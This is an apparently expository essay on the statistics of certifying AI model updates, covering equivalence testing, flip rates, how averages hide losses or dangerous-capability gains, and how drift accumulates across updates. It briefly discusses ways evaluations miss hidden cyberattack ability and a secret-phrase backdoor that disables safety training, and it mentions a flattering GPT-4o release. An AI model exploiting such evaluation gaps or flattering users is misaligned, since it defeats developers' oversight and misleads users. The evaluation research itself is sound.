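A significant loss is much more informative than a non-significant one, because the test limits how often equal versions produce a significant result. Kübler and colleagues recommend their test for catching bugs in serving software, where a change should not affect accuracy and any reliable sign of a loss deserves investigation. After the infrastructure bugs of 2025, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. After the prompt change that passed several weeks of testing in 2026, the company promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to its programming assistant's system prompt. Both measures increase the chance of detecting a real loss.

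The alarm is reliable only if the standard error is right. Benchmarks often contain related items, such as several questions about the same passage, and treating these as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. If the standard error is half what it should be, a one-sided test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 21%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes corrections for related items and repeated answers.

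A statistically significant loss may be real but too small to matter. With enough items, a test will flag a loss of a tenth of a point, which a developer might accept in return for a much cheaper model. To decide whether a loss is acceptably small, the developer needs to set a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and use a test designed to rule out anything larger.

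## How equivalence is tested against a stated margin

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the versions differ by at least the margin, so an update fails unless the data contradict that. Unlike in a test for a difference, the burden of proof is on the developer, and a small sample doesn't help an update to pass.

### The two one-sided tests

Let D be the updated version's true success rate minus the reference model's, and let d be the difference between their scores on N shared items. If a share f of the items flips, the standard error (SE) of d is about √(f/N). TOST then works as follows:

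1. Before running the test, the developer sets a margin m.
2. The first test starts from the hypothesis that the update is worse by the margin or more (D ≤ −m). The data contradict this if (d + m)/SE exceeds the one-sided cut-off of 1.645.
3. The second test starts from the hypothesis that the update is better by the margin or more (D ≥ m). The data contradict this if (m − d)/SE exceeds 1.645.
4. The developer declares the versions equivalent only if the data contradict both hypotheses.

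Suppose that, on a set of 5,000 problems, an updated model fails 260 that the old version solved and solves 240 that the old version failed, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The observed difference is −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.45 points. That difference is about 3.6 standard errors above −2 points and 5.4 below +2 points, so the versions are equivalent within 2 points.

Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval, from d − 1.645 SE to d + 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −m and m. In the example, this interval runs from −1.1 to +0.3 points. A 90% interval still limits false certificates to 5%. D cannot be both below −m and above m, so only one of the two tests can be wrong, and it is wrong at most 5% of the time.

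The standard error formula fails when there are very few flips. If none of 20 problems flipped, it would give a standard error of zero, so the updated model would pass at any margin. Small tests need an exact confidence interval instead.

### Testing in one direction

For a wanted capability, the developer needs only the first of the two tests, the non-inferiority test. The update passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −m. The upper end doesn't matter, so a version that has clearly improved by 5 points passes, although it would fail an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

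The table gives the approximate chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin when 10% of items flip.

| Items | No true loss | 1-point loss | 2-point loss | 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23% | 12% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 26% | 5% | under 1% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 72% | 5% | under 1% |

An updated model with a 2-point loss passes the equivalence test 5% of the time at any sample size. If the developer instead accepts every update that shows no significant loss, the same model passes a 200-item test 77% of the time. Under the equivalence test, an undamaged update is more likely to pass when the test has more items, which gives the developer a reason to run more. However, the smallest test rejects an undamaged update about three times in four.

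For a dangerous capability, the developer needs the second test, which requires the upper end of the interval to be below m. Suppose that, out of 200 cyberattack tasks, an updated model solves 10 that the reference model failed and fails 6 that the reference model solved. The observed gain is 2 points, but the interval extends to 5.3 points, so the developer can't claim that the gain is smaller than 5 points.

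Anything that lowers the new version's score makes this second test easier to pass, including faulty scoring. Singh scored the same set of answers from one small model to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using two rules for extracting the final answer. The score was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other. A scoring fault of that size in a test of a dangerous capability could hide a large gain.

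### Four possible outcomes

A difference test checks whether there is any difference at all, while an equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than the margin, so running both on the same data can give four combinations of results. These examples all have a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points.

| Items | Lost | Gained | Difference | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
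|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 260 | 240 | −0.4 | −1.1 to +0.3 | no | yes |
| 20,000 | 1,080 | 920 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 | yes | yes |
| 1,000 | 65 | 35 | −3.0 | −4.6 to −1.4 | yes | no |
| 200 | 12 | 8 | −2.0 | −5.7 to +1.7 | no | no |

A difference test alone gives the same result for the first and last comparisons, although the first shows that any difference is small and the last shows almost nothing. It also gives the same result for the second and third, although the second is good evidence that the loss is acceptable.

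The second row is consistent because a difference can be real and still be smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that compares two languages instead of two model versions. Its benchmark includes eight types of logic puzzle generated by the same rules in English and Korean. For the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, accuracy in English ranged from 2.7 points lower than in Korean to 5.0 points higher. All 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, set in advance.

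Choi and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, the paired test for a difference, on three puzzle types whose items matched across languages. They found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four models and described these results as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The evidence for a difference is weak, since none of the four p-values would survive a correction for testing 12 models. The scores on all eight puzzle types give a better example of a detectable difference within the margin. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% of 2,400 puzzles in English and 44.5% of 2,400 in Korean. If the puzzles are independent, the 90% interval for the gap runs from 2.6 to 7.4 points. This interval excludes zero and lies well inside the 10-point margin, but it would extend beyond a 5-point margin.

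### How many items an equivalence test needs

Singh provides tables for planning equivalence tests of compressed models. The number of items comes from the formula

N = (1.645 + 0.84)² × f/m²

where f is the flip rate and m is the margin, both written as proportions. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero and is meant to give the test 80% power. The number 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time. With a flip rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 1,855 items.

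This sample of 1,855 items gives only about 60% power. Each of the two one-sided tests fails 20% of the time, one when the update happens to do unusually badly and the other when it happens to do unusually well. The two tests never fail together, so their failure rates add up to 40%. To bring the total down to 20%, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which means replacing 0.84 with 1.28. Every sample size then grows by about 39%, and 1,855 becomes about 2,570.

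The table compares some of the published figures with the corrected ones. The flip rates are medians from comparisons of compressed models with their originals.

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Published, ±2 points | 80% power, ±2 points | 80% power, ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 2,880 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 4,150 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 6,560 |
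| WinoGrande | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 11,990 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 10,280 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. That is enough to certify a typical compressed model within 2 points under the published figure, but about 320 too few under the corrected one. The smallest margin the full benchmark supports with 80% power is about 2.2 points.

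The correction also reverses the paper's remark that detecting a difference of a given size takes more items than certifying equivalence within a margin of that size. At a 12% flip rate, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power in a two-sided test takes about 2,355 items. That is more than the paper's figure of 1,855 for equivalence but fewer than the corrected figure of 2,570. Singh considered using 1.96 in place of 1.645 but rejected it because it would have raised every figure by 27%. Using 1.96 would have been wrong in principle, but the resulting sample sizes would have been closer to the correct ones and given about 75% power.

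The published numbers are correct for a developer who needs to show only that an update is not worse, or only that it is not more capable, because a one-sided test can fail in only one way. They also need no correction for power when the true difference is well away from zero, because only one of the two tests is then likely to fail, but the margin in the formula must be reduced by the size of that difference. If an update is truly 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, the formula uses a margin of 1 point, and the number of items required at a 12% flip rate rises to 7,420.

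The correction does not change the tables' other conclusions. Treating the two versions' results as separate samples would still require 4.2 times as many items overall, and between 2.3 and 14.7 times as many on individual benchmarks. The number of items needed still depends on the flip rate, not on difficulty. MMLU needs almost three times as many items as GPQA, although GPQA is harder. Flip rates also vary widely within a benchmark. On GSM8K, the flip rates for the middle half of comparisons ranged from 4.0% to 19.8%. A developer should therefore measure the flip rate of its own update, especially after further training, since the tables cover only compression.

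### What published comparisons were able to show

The flip rates come from Singh's "atlas" of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, drawn from published item-by-item results. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The older 1,398 comparisons involve models from around 2023 that volunteers compressed, and the newer 309 involve versions of Llama 3.1 that the software company Red Hat compressed and tested.

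Most comparisons established neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points:

- In the older part, 4.9% passed the equivalence test and 26.5% showed a significant difference. The inconclusive share was 69.2%.
- In the newer part, 17.2% passed and 6.1% showed a significant difference. The inconclusive share was 77.7%.

These percentages add up to slightly more than 100, which suggests that 11 comparisons were both significantly different and equivalent. The percentages come from tests on actual results, so the error in the planning formula does not affect them.

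The inconclusive results are largely due to small samples. In the older part, 1,311 of the 1,398 comparisons cover only one MMLU subject, such as high-school geography, which has 198 questions. In the newer part, 192 of the 309 cover only one task from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks that typically have 250 questions each. At BBH's median flip rate of 4.4%, the 90% interval for 250 questions extends 2.2 points in each direction, so even two models with identical scores would fail the test. The same models might well have passed on the whole benchmark.

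The median flip rate in the atlas was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in score of 2.2 points. This ratio was almost the same in both parts of the atlas, although the newer models flipped only about a third as many items. Of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, 128 still had flips. In the most extreme of these, a compressed model stopped answering 34 of the 198 geography questions correctly and started answering 34 others correctly.

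The five-to-one ratio depends on the number of items, so it should not be read as a fixed property of compression. With 198 questions, a 12% flip rate and no true change, half of all comparisons would show a net change of more than 1.7 points by chance. A larger benchmark would reduce the part of the net change that is due to chance but leave the flip rate about the same, so the ratio would rise.

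Singh audited 16 equivalence claims from papers on compression methods, descriptions of published models and software vendors' documents. None stated a margin in advance. None included item-by-item results for the benchmarks it relied on, so outsiders could not run a paired test, although three released such results for other benchmarks. Five did not give enough usable information to assess the sample size, and two of these presented their main evidence only as a chart.

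Ten of the other 11 claims each rested on about 12,000 to 43,000 items, which is ample for a 2-point margin even after the correction. The remaining claim, from the paper that introduced the quantization method GPTQ, rested on 1,838 items, and Singh estimated that it needed 2,010. He treated this shortfall as uncertain because a lower but plausible flip rate reduced the requirement to 1,364. The corrected formula raises that lower figure to about 1,890, so the test falls short at either flip rate. These assessments rely on flip rates borrowed from the atlas, and none implies that a compressed model was worse. They also pool items across benchmarks, so a large total does not mean that each skill was tested on enough items.

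### The same method can produce different models

A certificate covers the model that the developer tested, which may differ from another model made by the same method. Singh demonstrated this with GPTQ and AWQ, which compress weights to 4 bits and use a small sample of text to decide how to round them. For each of four models, he drew five samples from the same collection, ran both methods on each sample, and tested the resulting models on MMLU and GSM8K.

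In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the text sample. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, GPTQ was 2.2 points ahead with one sample and 2.3 points behind with another. On average the methods were 0.58 points apart, but 17.7% of items flipped between them. By the corrected formula, certifying that the methods are within 2 points of each other would take about 3,780 items, but the experiment used 1,000.

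Three of the five reversals occurred on GSM8K, where the test was too small to rule out chance. The two on MMLU are more convincing because MMLU has 14,042 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, GPTQ ranged from 4.7 points behind AWQ to 1.8 points ahead. Averaging over the five text samples usually gave a stable ranking. A developer that compresses each new version needs to test the files it will release, because passing results from an earlier run of the same method are weak evidence about them.

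Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard, which he says applies equally to successive versions of a model:

1. State the margin in advance.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate beside the net change.
4. Compare the number of items used with the number required.
5. Release the item-by-item results.

The fourth line should use the corrected numbers. The fifth is the most useful to outsiders, who could use it to calculate everything else, including the result at a margin they choose. The sample-size tables apply only to items marked right or wrong. For graded answers, such as essay scores, the developer would have to replace the flip rate with the measured variance of the score differences.

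### Choosing the margin

The researchers set the margins themselves in all of this work, on different grounds. Choi and colleagues used 10 points, the same tolerance they had used to sort puzzles by difficulty. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, compared error counts using a margin of 0.5 errors, about a fifth of the usual number per passage. Singh applied a uniform margin of 2 points because the audited sources had given none. One vendor came close to discussing a margin in a document, but wrote only that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

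None of these margins is based on how much a loss would matter to the people who use the model. That seems the right basis for a wanted capability, and it means the margin can vary with the use and the starting success rate. A 2-point loss from 50% removes one success in 25, but the same loss from 98% doubles the number of failures. For a dangerous capability, the margin should depend on how close the reference model is to the level at which it would need stricter safeguards. With a 2-point margin, an update could raise a model's success rate on cyberattack tasks from 1% to almost 3% and still pass.

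Testers must also set the margin before they see the results. Singh at first mistakenly used the largest difference each source reported as its margin, and concluded that four of 12 claims rested on too few items. He later withdrew that analysis because a measured result is not a tolerance that anyone had adopted, and the count fell to one of 11. A developer could make the opposite error by seeing an interval of −3.6 to −0.4 points and then declaring a margin of 4.

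The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. At a 12% flip rate, 80% power takes about 1,140 items for a 3-point margin, 2,570 for 2 points, 10,280 for 1 point and 41,110 for half a point. The half-point margin would need more items than the 25,282 in all six of the benchmarks that Kübler and colleagues used. Testing more items costs more, so developers have a financial reason to prefer wide margins, as well as the obvious commercial one.

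A certificate of equivalence means little if the margin is too wide. A model could lose 9 points and still be "equivalent" within 10, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that passing at their margin does not imply equal accuracy. Stating the margin at least lets readers see how large a loss the test would have allowed. Publishing the interval helps more, because readers can then apply a margin of their own. If the interval runs from −1.1 to +0.3 points, the versions are equivalent at any margin above 1.1, whatever margin the developer preferred. But neither step determines how much loss is acceptable. Customers or a regulator would be better placed to set that limit than a developer that wants its update to pass, and they would need to consider whether each later update could lose that much again.

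Even with a narrow margin, an equivalence result applies only to what the test measures. Kim and colleagues asked professional translators to score coherent translated documents and documents stitched together from several systems' translations. The average scores were equivalent within 3 points on a 100-point scale. But when three raters saw matched passages side by side and had to pick the one that read like the work of a single translator, they chose the coherent passage in 87.3% of trials. The scores covered the quality of each segment but not how the segments fitted together.

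## What a comparison of total scores leaves out

A developer can run an equivalence test correctly, with a sensible margin and enough items, and still certify an update that differs from the reference model in ways that matter. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied Clef, a model with 27 billion weights that answers each question by choosing from a fixed list of options. Over 31,275 questions, a copy compressed to 4 bits gave only six fewer correct answers than the original. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to +0.14 percentage points, so the two versions are equivalent even at a margin of 0.2 points, a tenth of the margin Singh used. Yet the copy missed 436 questions that the original answered correctly, and correctly answered 430 that the original missed.

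### Flips as changed behaviour

Researchers noticed this problem in image recognition before they studied it in language models. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) imagined a photo software update that makes fewer mistakes overall but introduces *negative flips*, which are mistakes on photos the old version labelled correctly. Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, each labelled 78.3% of test images correctly but differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of images. In a similar experiment, training the new network to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right, cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the overall error rate by 0.2 percentage points.

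In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted how many answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right when language models were compressed. Accuracy usually changed by less than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Gains roughly balanced losses because, Dutta and colleagues explain, models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more easily, and some change to the correct option. When they compressed Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 13.2% of its wrong answers on the MMLU benchmark changed, compared with 5.0% of its right answers. Models with many flips also did worse than their originals in open-ended conversation, which suggests that the flips reflected wider changes.

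A single flip may be due to chance. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to check whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. The experiment compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B, putting 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each model ten times. For each question, the index divides the change in the share of correct answers by a standard error, and a result above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as reliable change.

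Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than its predecessor. It reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably got worse on 254, which together make up 28% of all questions. The median change on these questions was nine answers in ten.

The index probably counts too many changes because it uses one standard error for every question, which is too small for questions a model solves about half the time. A difference of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable change, but on such a question, two sets of ten answers from an unchanged model would differ by at least that much about half the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the largest changes, since a difference of nine or more would arise only about 4 times in 100,000. At least half of Qwen's 560 changes were that large.

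Cacioli also reports that Qwen's 254 losses were within the range produced by randomly swapping the version labels, which had an upper limit of 299. But randomly dividing 560 changes into gains and losses would give about the same limit. The check therefore tests the balance between gains and losses and doesn't show that the individual changes were noise. The results for Llama, which gained 1.6 points, are harder to interpret because the paper gives two incompatible totals for the changed questions, 426 and 591.

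### Which flips matter

Many flips are harmless. Kübler and colleagues found flips after rerunning an unchanged model, and they argue that there is no principled threshold for how many flips make a model degraded. A developer can at least measure how many flips occur without any deliberate change to the model. Blagojevich and Sunderland did this on 2,400 questions by restarting the server, switching the serving software, changing the batch size and changing the code for one type of calculation. These changes altered 0–0.92% of decisions in two models. Compression to 8 bits altered 0.9–2.1%, and compression to 4 bits altered 3.5–5.8%. The effects of 4-bit compression were clearly larger than every source of noise, but a few of the 8-bit effects were not.

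Even flips that exceed this background level may do little harm. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) studies reward models, which score other models' answers so that developers can train on the scores or select the best answer. Compressing one small reward model to 4 bits changed 119 of its 2,985 choices between pairs of answers, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

Most such flips involve near-ties. If compression shifts the gap between two answers' scores by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, a choice with an original gap of m flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ). This probability is 16% when the gap equals σ and about 2% when the gap is twice as large. Shewale and colleagues tried 30 combinations of scoring model and compression method, and the formula overestimated the total flip rate in all of them. The flips did cluster where the gap was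 small, as the formula predicted.

How much a flip matters depends on whether it changes the final result. When compressed reward models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, they chose a different text from the original on 15–66% of problems, but the final answer changed on only 3–10%. Helpful and harmful flips can also stop balancing out under harder conditions. On problems that included persuasive wrong solutions, one 4-bit method caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones among the smaller models. A different 4-bit method had the opposite effect on another family of models.

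### Several capabilities at once

A total score can also hide a large loss in one skill. Suppose a developer tests ten skills with 1,000 items each, and an update lowers the score on one skill by 10 points without affecting the others. The average falls by 1 point. At a 12% flip rate, the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to −0.4 points, so the update passes a test with a 2-point margin. The average could hide a 10-point gain in cyberattack skill in the same way.

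Real updates have uneven effects. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, where it did better on about two questions for every three on which it did worse. Qwen3 improved in physics but got worse in law.

The developer can avoid this problem by requiring the update to pass a separate test for each capability. These tests don't need the statistical correction usually made when each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, because the update must pass all of them to be certified. If a capability has truly fallen by more than the margin, the update has at most a 5% chance of passing that capability's test, and so of being certified, regardless of the other results.

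However, a good update may easily fail one test by bad luck. The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem, assuming the update has changed nothing, the tests are independent, and each is an equivalence test with a 2-point margin and a 12% flip rate.

| Skills tested | Chance of passing all, at 80% power each | Power each test needs for an 80% chance overall | Items needed per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
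| 1 | 80% | 80% | 2,570 |
| 5 | 33% | 95.6% | 4,020 |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | 4,640 |
| 20 | 1% | 98.9% | 5,250 |

Testing ten skills would take about 46,400 items in total, nearly twice as many as Kübler and colleagues had in their six benchmarks. Results on related skills tend to rise and fall together, so the chances of passing are somewhat better than the table suggests. Even so, a developer has a strong incentive to test fewer skills or to rely on the average.

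Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that some of this testing is unavoidable. To measure a model's performance to within ε in each of m settings that have nothing in common, a tester needs a number of tests that grows in proportion to m/ε². When the settings overlap, the tester can count the same item towards several of them, weighting it by how typical it is of each. The number of tests then depends mainly on how much the settings overlap.

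Separate tests still cover only the skills someone thought to test. For example, OpenAI might well have released its flattering GPT-4o update even with stricter margins, because none of the launch evaluations measured flattery.

### Evaluations that make models look alike

Two models can also appear equivalent because the evaluation is too crude to separate them. In medicine, *assay sensitivity* is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, imagine a trial so badly organised that half the patients in each group take the new drug and half take the old one. The groups would do about equally well however different the drugs were, so the trial would probably appear to show that the new drug is not inferior. A trial meant to prove that a drug is better succeeds only if it finds a difference, but a non-inferiority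 trial has no such built-in check.

Unreliable scoring makes the difference between two versions of an AI model look smaller than it is. If a scorer marks a random share e of answers wrongly, a true difference D shrinks to (1 − 2e)D. With 20% of answers marked wrongly, a 3-point loss looks like a 1.8-point loss and falls within a 2-point margin. Testing more items makes the damaged update more likely to pass.

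Questions that are too easy or too hard also reduce the effect of a loss on the total score. If both versions always solve 60% of the questions and always fail 20%, a 9-point loss on the remaining 20% lowers the total by 1.8 points. Cacioli excluded 1,348 of the 2,000 questions from the main analysis of the Qwen pair because the models' scores were at the floor or ceiling, where the experiment could not detect change.

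Weak prompting is a particular concern when testing for dangerous capabilities. If testers give both versions too few tools or attempts to complete any cyberattack task, both score zero and the update appears to have added no capability. Software faults can hide changes in the same way. In experiments by Kübler and colleagues, the original Llama 3.3 70B scored close to zero on the MATH benchmark because the software misread its answers, so they dropped the benchmark's 5,000 questions for that model. If they had kept the questions, a compressed version could have lost much of the original's mathematical ability and still matched its score.

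The European Medicines Agency suggests adding a placebo group to non-inferiority trials where possible. If the trial can't show that the established drug works better than the placebo, its finding that the new drug matches the established one is worth little. An AI developer can run a similar check by putting a version known to be worse than the reference by more than the margin through the same evaluation. If that version passes, the developer should not trust the update's pass either.

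Kübler and colleagues checked their own test in a similar way. It flagged all three models compressed to 4 bits and a pruned model that scored 2.6 points below its original. The pruned model is a useful control because its loss is close to a typical margin. One of the 4-bit models lost 39 points, apparently because of a bug in the serving software, and detecting a loss that large is weak evidence that the test would detect a loss of 3 points. The control must also differ in the relevant skill. To check a test for gains in hacking ability, a developer would need a version known to be better at hacking, perhaps through extra training or better tools.

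### Rare and concentrated failures

Rare failures barely change an average score, even when they are severe. When Anthropic's 2025 routing bug was affecting only 0.8% of requests, it could have lowered the success rate by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected answer had been wrong. An equivalence test with a 2-point margin and plenty of items would therefore have passed the faulty service. That result would have given no warning of the bug's worst hour, when it affected 16% of requests and could have lowered the success rate by well over 2 points.

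A perfect result also doesn't rule out failures. Blagojevich and Sunderland calculate that finding no flips in 2,400 decisions is compatible with a flip rate of up to 0.15%. For a service that answers a million requests a day, that would mean up to 1,500 changed answers daily.

Random sampling can bound a model's overall failure rate, but it is much less useful for a claim that the model can add any two numbers or will never break a certain rule. Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for such claims. In their setting, each input is a string of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. A tester may try T of them, choosing each one in light of earlier results, and must then estimate, to within M, how many inputs the model fails on. If T(2M + 1) is no more than a quarter of 2ⁿ, no method succeeds at least two-thirds of the time for every model.

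The proof works as follows:

1. Toss a coin to choose between a perfect model and one that fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs.
2. The T tests hit the block at most a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases, the tester sees only correct answers and can't tell which model it has.
3. No estimate is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so the tester's answer must be wrong for at least one of the two models.
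4. The tester therefore fails at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time, which is more than a third.

There are about a billion possible 30-bit inputs. By this argument, 100,000 tests cannot reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on 2,683 of them.

The result assumes that the tester can only query the model and that the failures could be anywhere. Considering only simple models doesn't help much, because a very small circuit can check whether an input lies between two numbers and fail if it does. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. Other restrictions make testing easy. For example, the models might all be parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss a wrong one only about once in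 1,000 times.

The theorem also concerns the exact number of failures. In the example, 2,683 failures are about 0.00025% of inputs, too few to change an average noticeably. The theorem therefore doesn't affect equivalence tests of success rates, but those tests can't support a claim that an update has introduced no new failures, such as one triggered by a secret phrase that switches off the model's safety training.

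### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Marking answers right or wrong discards most of what a model writes. Distribution tests compare the answers themselves, so they can pick up changes in tone, refusals or choice of tools without needing to know the correct answer. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses this approach to check which model an API is serving. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the reference model and the API, then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two. One version of the test counts the substitutions needed to align two answers. If answers from different sets need significantly more substitutions than answers from the same set, the tester concludes that the models differ.

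*AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar test to the tools that agents choose. Suppose that on one task the reference model searches the web 70% of the time and answers directly 30% of the time, while the suspect model does so 60% and 40% of the time. The squared distance between the two sets of rates is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With enough runs, the test can detect any difference in these rates.

Both methods test for a difference, so a pass may only mean that the sample was small. With a large sample, they would flag almost any deliberate update, including an improvement. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) instead presents tests that conclude two distributions are equivalent only if the data rule out a distance of θ or more, much as TOST does for averages. A version based on a normal approximation can wrongly conclude equivalence too often when θ is small. Another version uses resampling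 to control these errors better, but it is less likely to detect equivalence when the distributions really are close.

Choosing θ is difficult because the distance has no obvious meaning to a model's users. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest value at which the test reaches a chosen power. The margin should depend on how much change matters, but this method bases it on what can be established from the sample.

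*Total variation* is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two models assign to each possible output. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals on the same preceding text. The flip rate, which is the share of positions at which the most probable next word changed, was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence, a more common measure, was less reliable across different models and texts. In 11% of pairs of compression methods whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL divergence gave the smaller distance to the method that changed more words, compared with 1% for total variation.

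Total variation also limits how far any score can move. If two models' distributions of complete answers differ by at most 2% on a set of prompts, no pass-or-fail score on those prompts can differ by more than 2 points on average. This includes scores nobody thought to calculate, such as one for flattery. But Felicio's measurements are for single words, and small differences can accumulate over an answer. A difference of 1% at each of 200 words would allow the distributions of complete answers to differ by as much as 87%, far too much for a useful certificate. Even a much tighter limit would apply only to the prompts tested.

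## How undetected changes add up over a series of updates

Suppose a developer releases five updates to a fully tested model and compares each version only with the one before it, on the same 1,000 problems. The original model solves 80% of them, and each update lowers the score by 1.5 percentage points.

### A chain in which every comparison passes

In the table, z is the statistic from McNemar's test, (L − G)/√(L + G), where L and G are the numbers of lost and gained items. A loss is significant in a one-sided test when z is above 1.645.

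| Version | Score | Lost and gained since previous version | z against previous version | Change from version 0 | Lowest possible z against version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | | | | |
| 1 | 78.5% | 58 lost, 43 gained | 1.5 | −1.5 points | 1.5 |
| 2 | 77.0% | 58 lost, 43 gained | 1.5 | −3.0 points | 2.1 |
| 3 | 75.5% | 58 lost, 43 gained | 1.5 | −4.5 points | 2.6 |
| 4 | 74.0% | 58 lost, 43 gained | 1.5 | −6.0 points | 3.0 |
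| 5 | 72.5% | 58 lost, 43 gained | 1.5 | −7.5 points | 3.3 |

All five updates pass, but version 5 solves 75 fewer problems than version 0. The last column assumes that no problem flips back, so versions 0 and 5 differ on 505 problems. In practice, later versions solve some of the lost problems again, so the two versions differ on fewer problems and the same net loss is more statistically significant. If version 5 has lost 163 problems and gained 88, z is 4.7, and equally good versions would show a loss this significant about once in a million comparisons. Comparing each new version with version 0 would have revealed the decline at the second update.

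Real results would vary more than this. If each update truly lost 1.5 points, each comparison would have about a 44% chance of detecting the loss. If the results were independent, all five comparisons would pass only about 6% of the time. With 200 problems instead of 1,000, that would rise to about 41%.

### Why equivalence tests do not prevent the decline

Suppose the developer switches to an equivalence test with 6,000 items and a 2-point margin. Each update changes whether the model answers correctly on 8% of the items and lowers its true accuracy by 1 point. The standard error is √(0.08/6,000), or 0.37 points, so an update passes if its measured loss is below 2 − 1.645 × 0.37, or 1.4 points. Each update has a 0.86 probability of passing. If the results are independent, all five updates pass about 48% of the time, and the last version is then 5 points worse than the first.

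On the same data, a one-sided test for a difference would also detect each 1-point loss 86% of the time. Most of these losses are therefore detectable, and the developer accepts them because they are smaller than the margin. A larger test does not stop the losses from adding up. With 60,000 items, an update that loses 1.5 points passes more than 99% of the time, and five such updates lose 7.5 points in total.

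### What several certificates guarantee together

Let Dᵢ be the true success rate of version i minus that of version i − 1. The intermediate versions cancel when these differences are added, so the drift after k updates is

D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ

If all k certificates are correct, each difference is smaller than the margin m in either direction, so the total drift is smaller than km. Five certificates with a 2-point margin guarantee only that the total drift is below 10 points.

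Each certificate also has a probability of up to α of being wrong. The probability that at least one of k certificates is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities, kα. At the 5% level, this bound is 25% for five tests and reaches 100% at 20 tests, where it becomes uninformative.

The error probability is lower if the developer stops at the first failure. A drift of km or more requires at least one update that changed the success rate by m or more. That update passes its test at most 5% of the time, so the whole chain also passes at most 5% of the time. The bound of kα is needed when the developer replaces each rejected update with another and continues, and k must then include the failed tests.

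*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proves a version of the additive bound for a developer who compares each update with a reference that is only occasionally replaced. The total loss is at most the tolerance for the current update plus the tolerances for all the replacements. With a 2-point tolerance for updates and three replacements that may each lose 1 point, the limit is 5 points, however many updates came in between. The proof requires the same scoring and distribution of tasks throughout, so a developer who changes the benchmark can't simply add the results.

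Several researchers control the growing error probability by dividing one error budget among all the updates. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, give update t a share of 6α/(π²t²), where α is the total budget. If α is 5%, the first update gets 3.0% and the tenth gets 0.03%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

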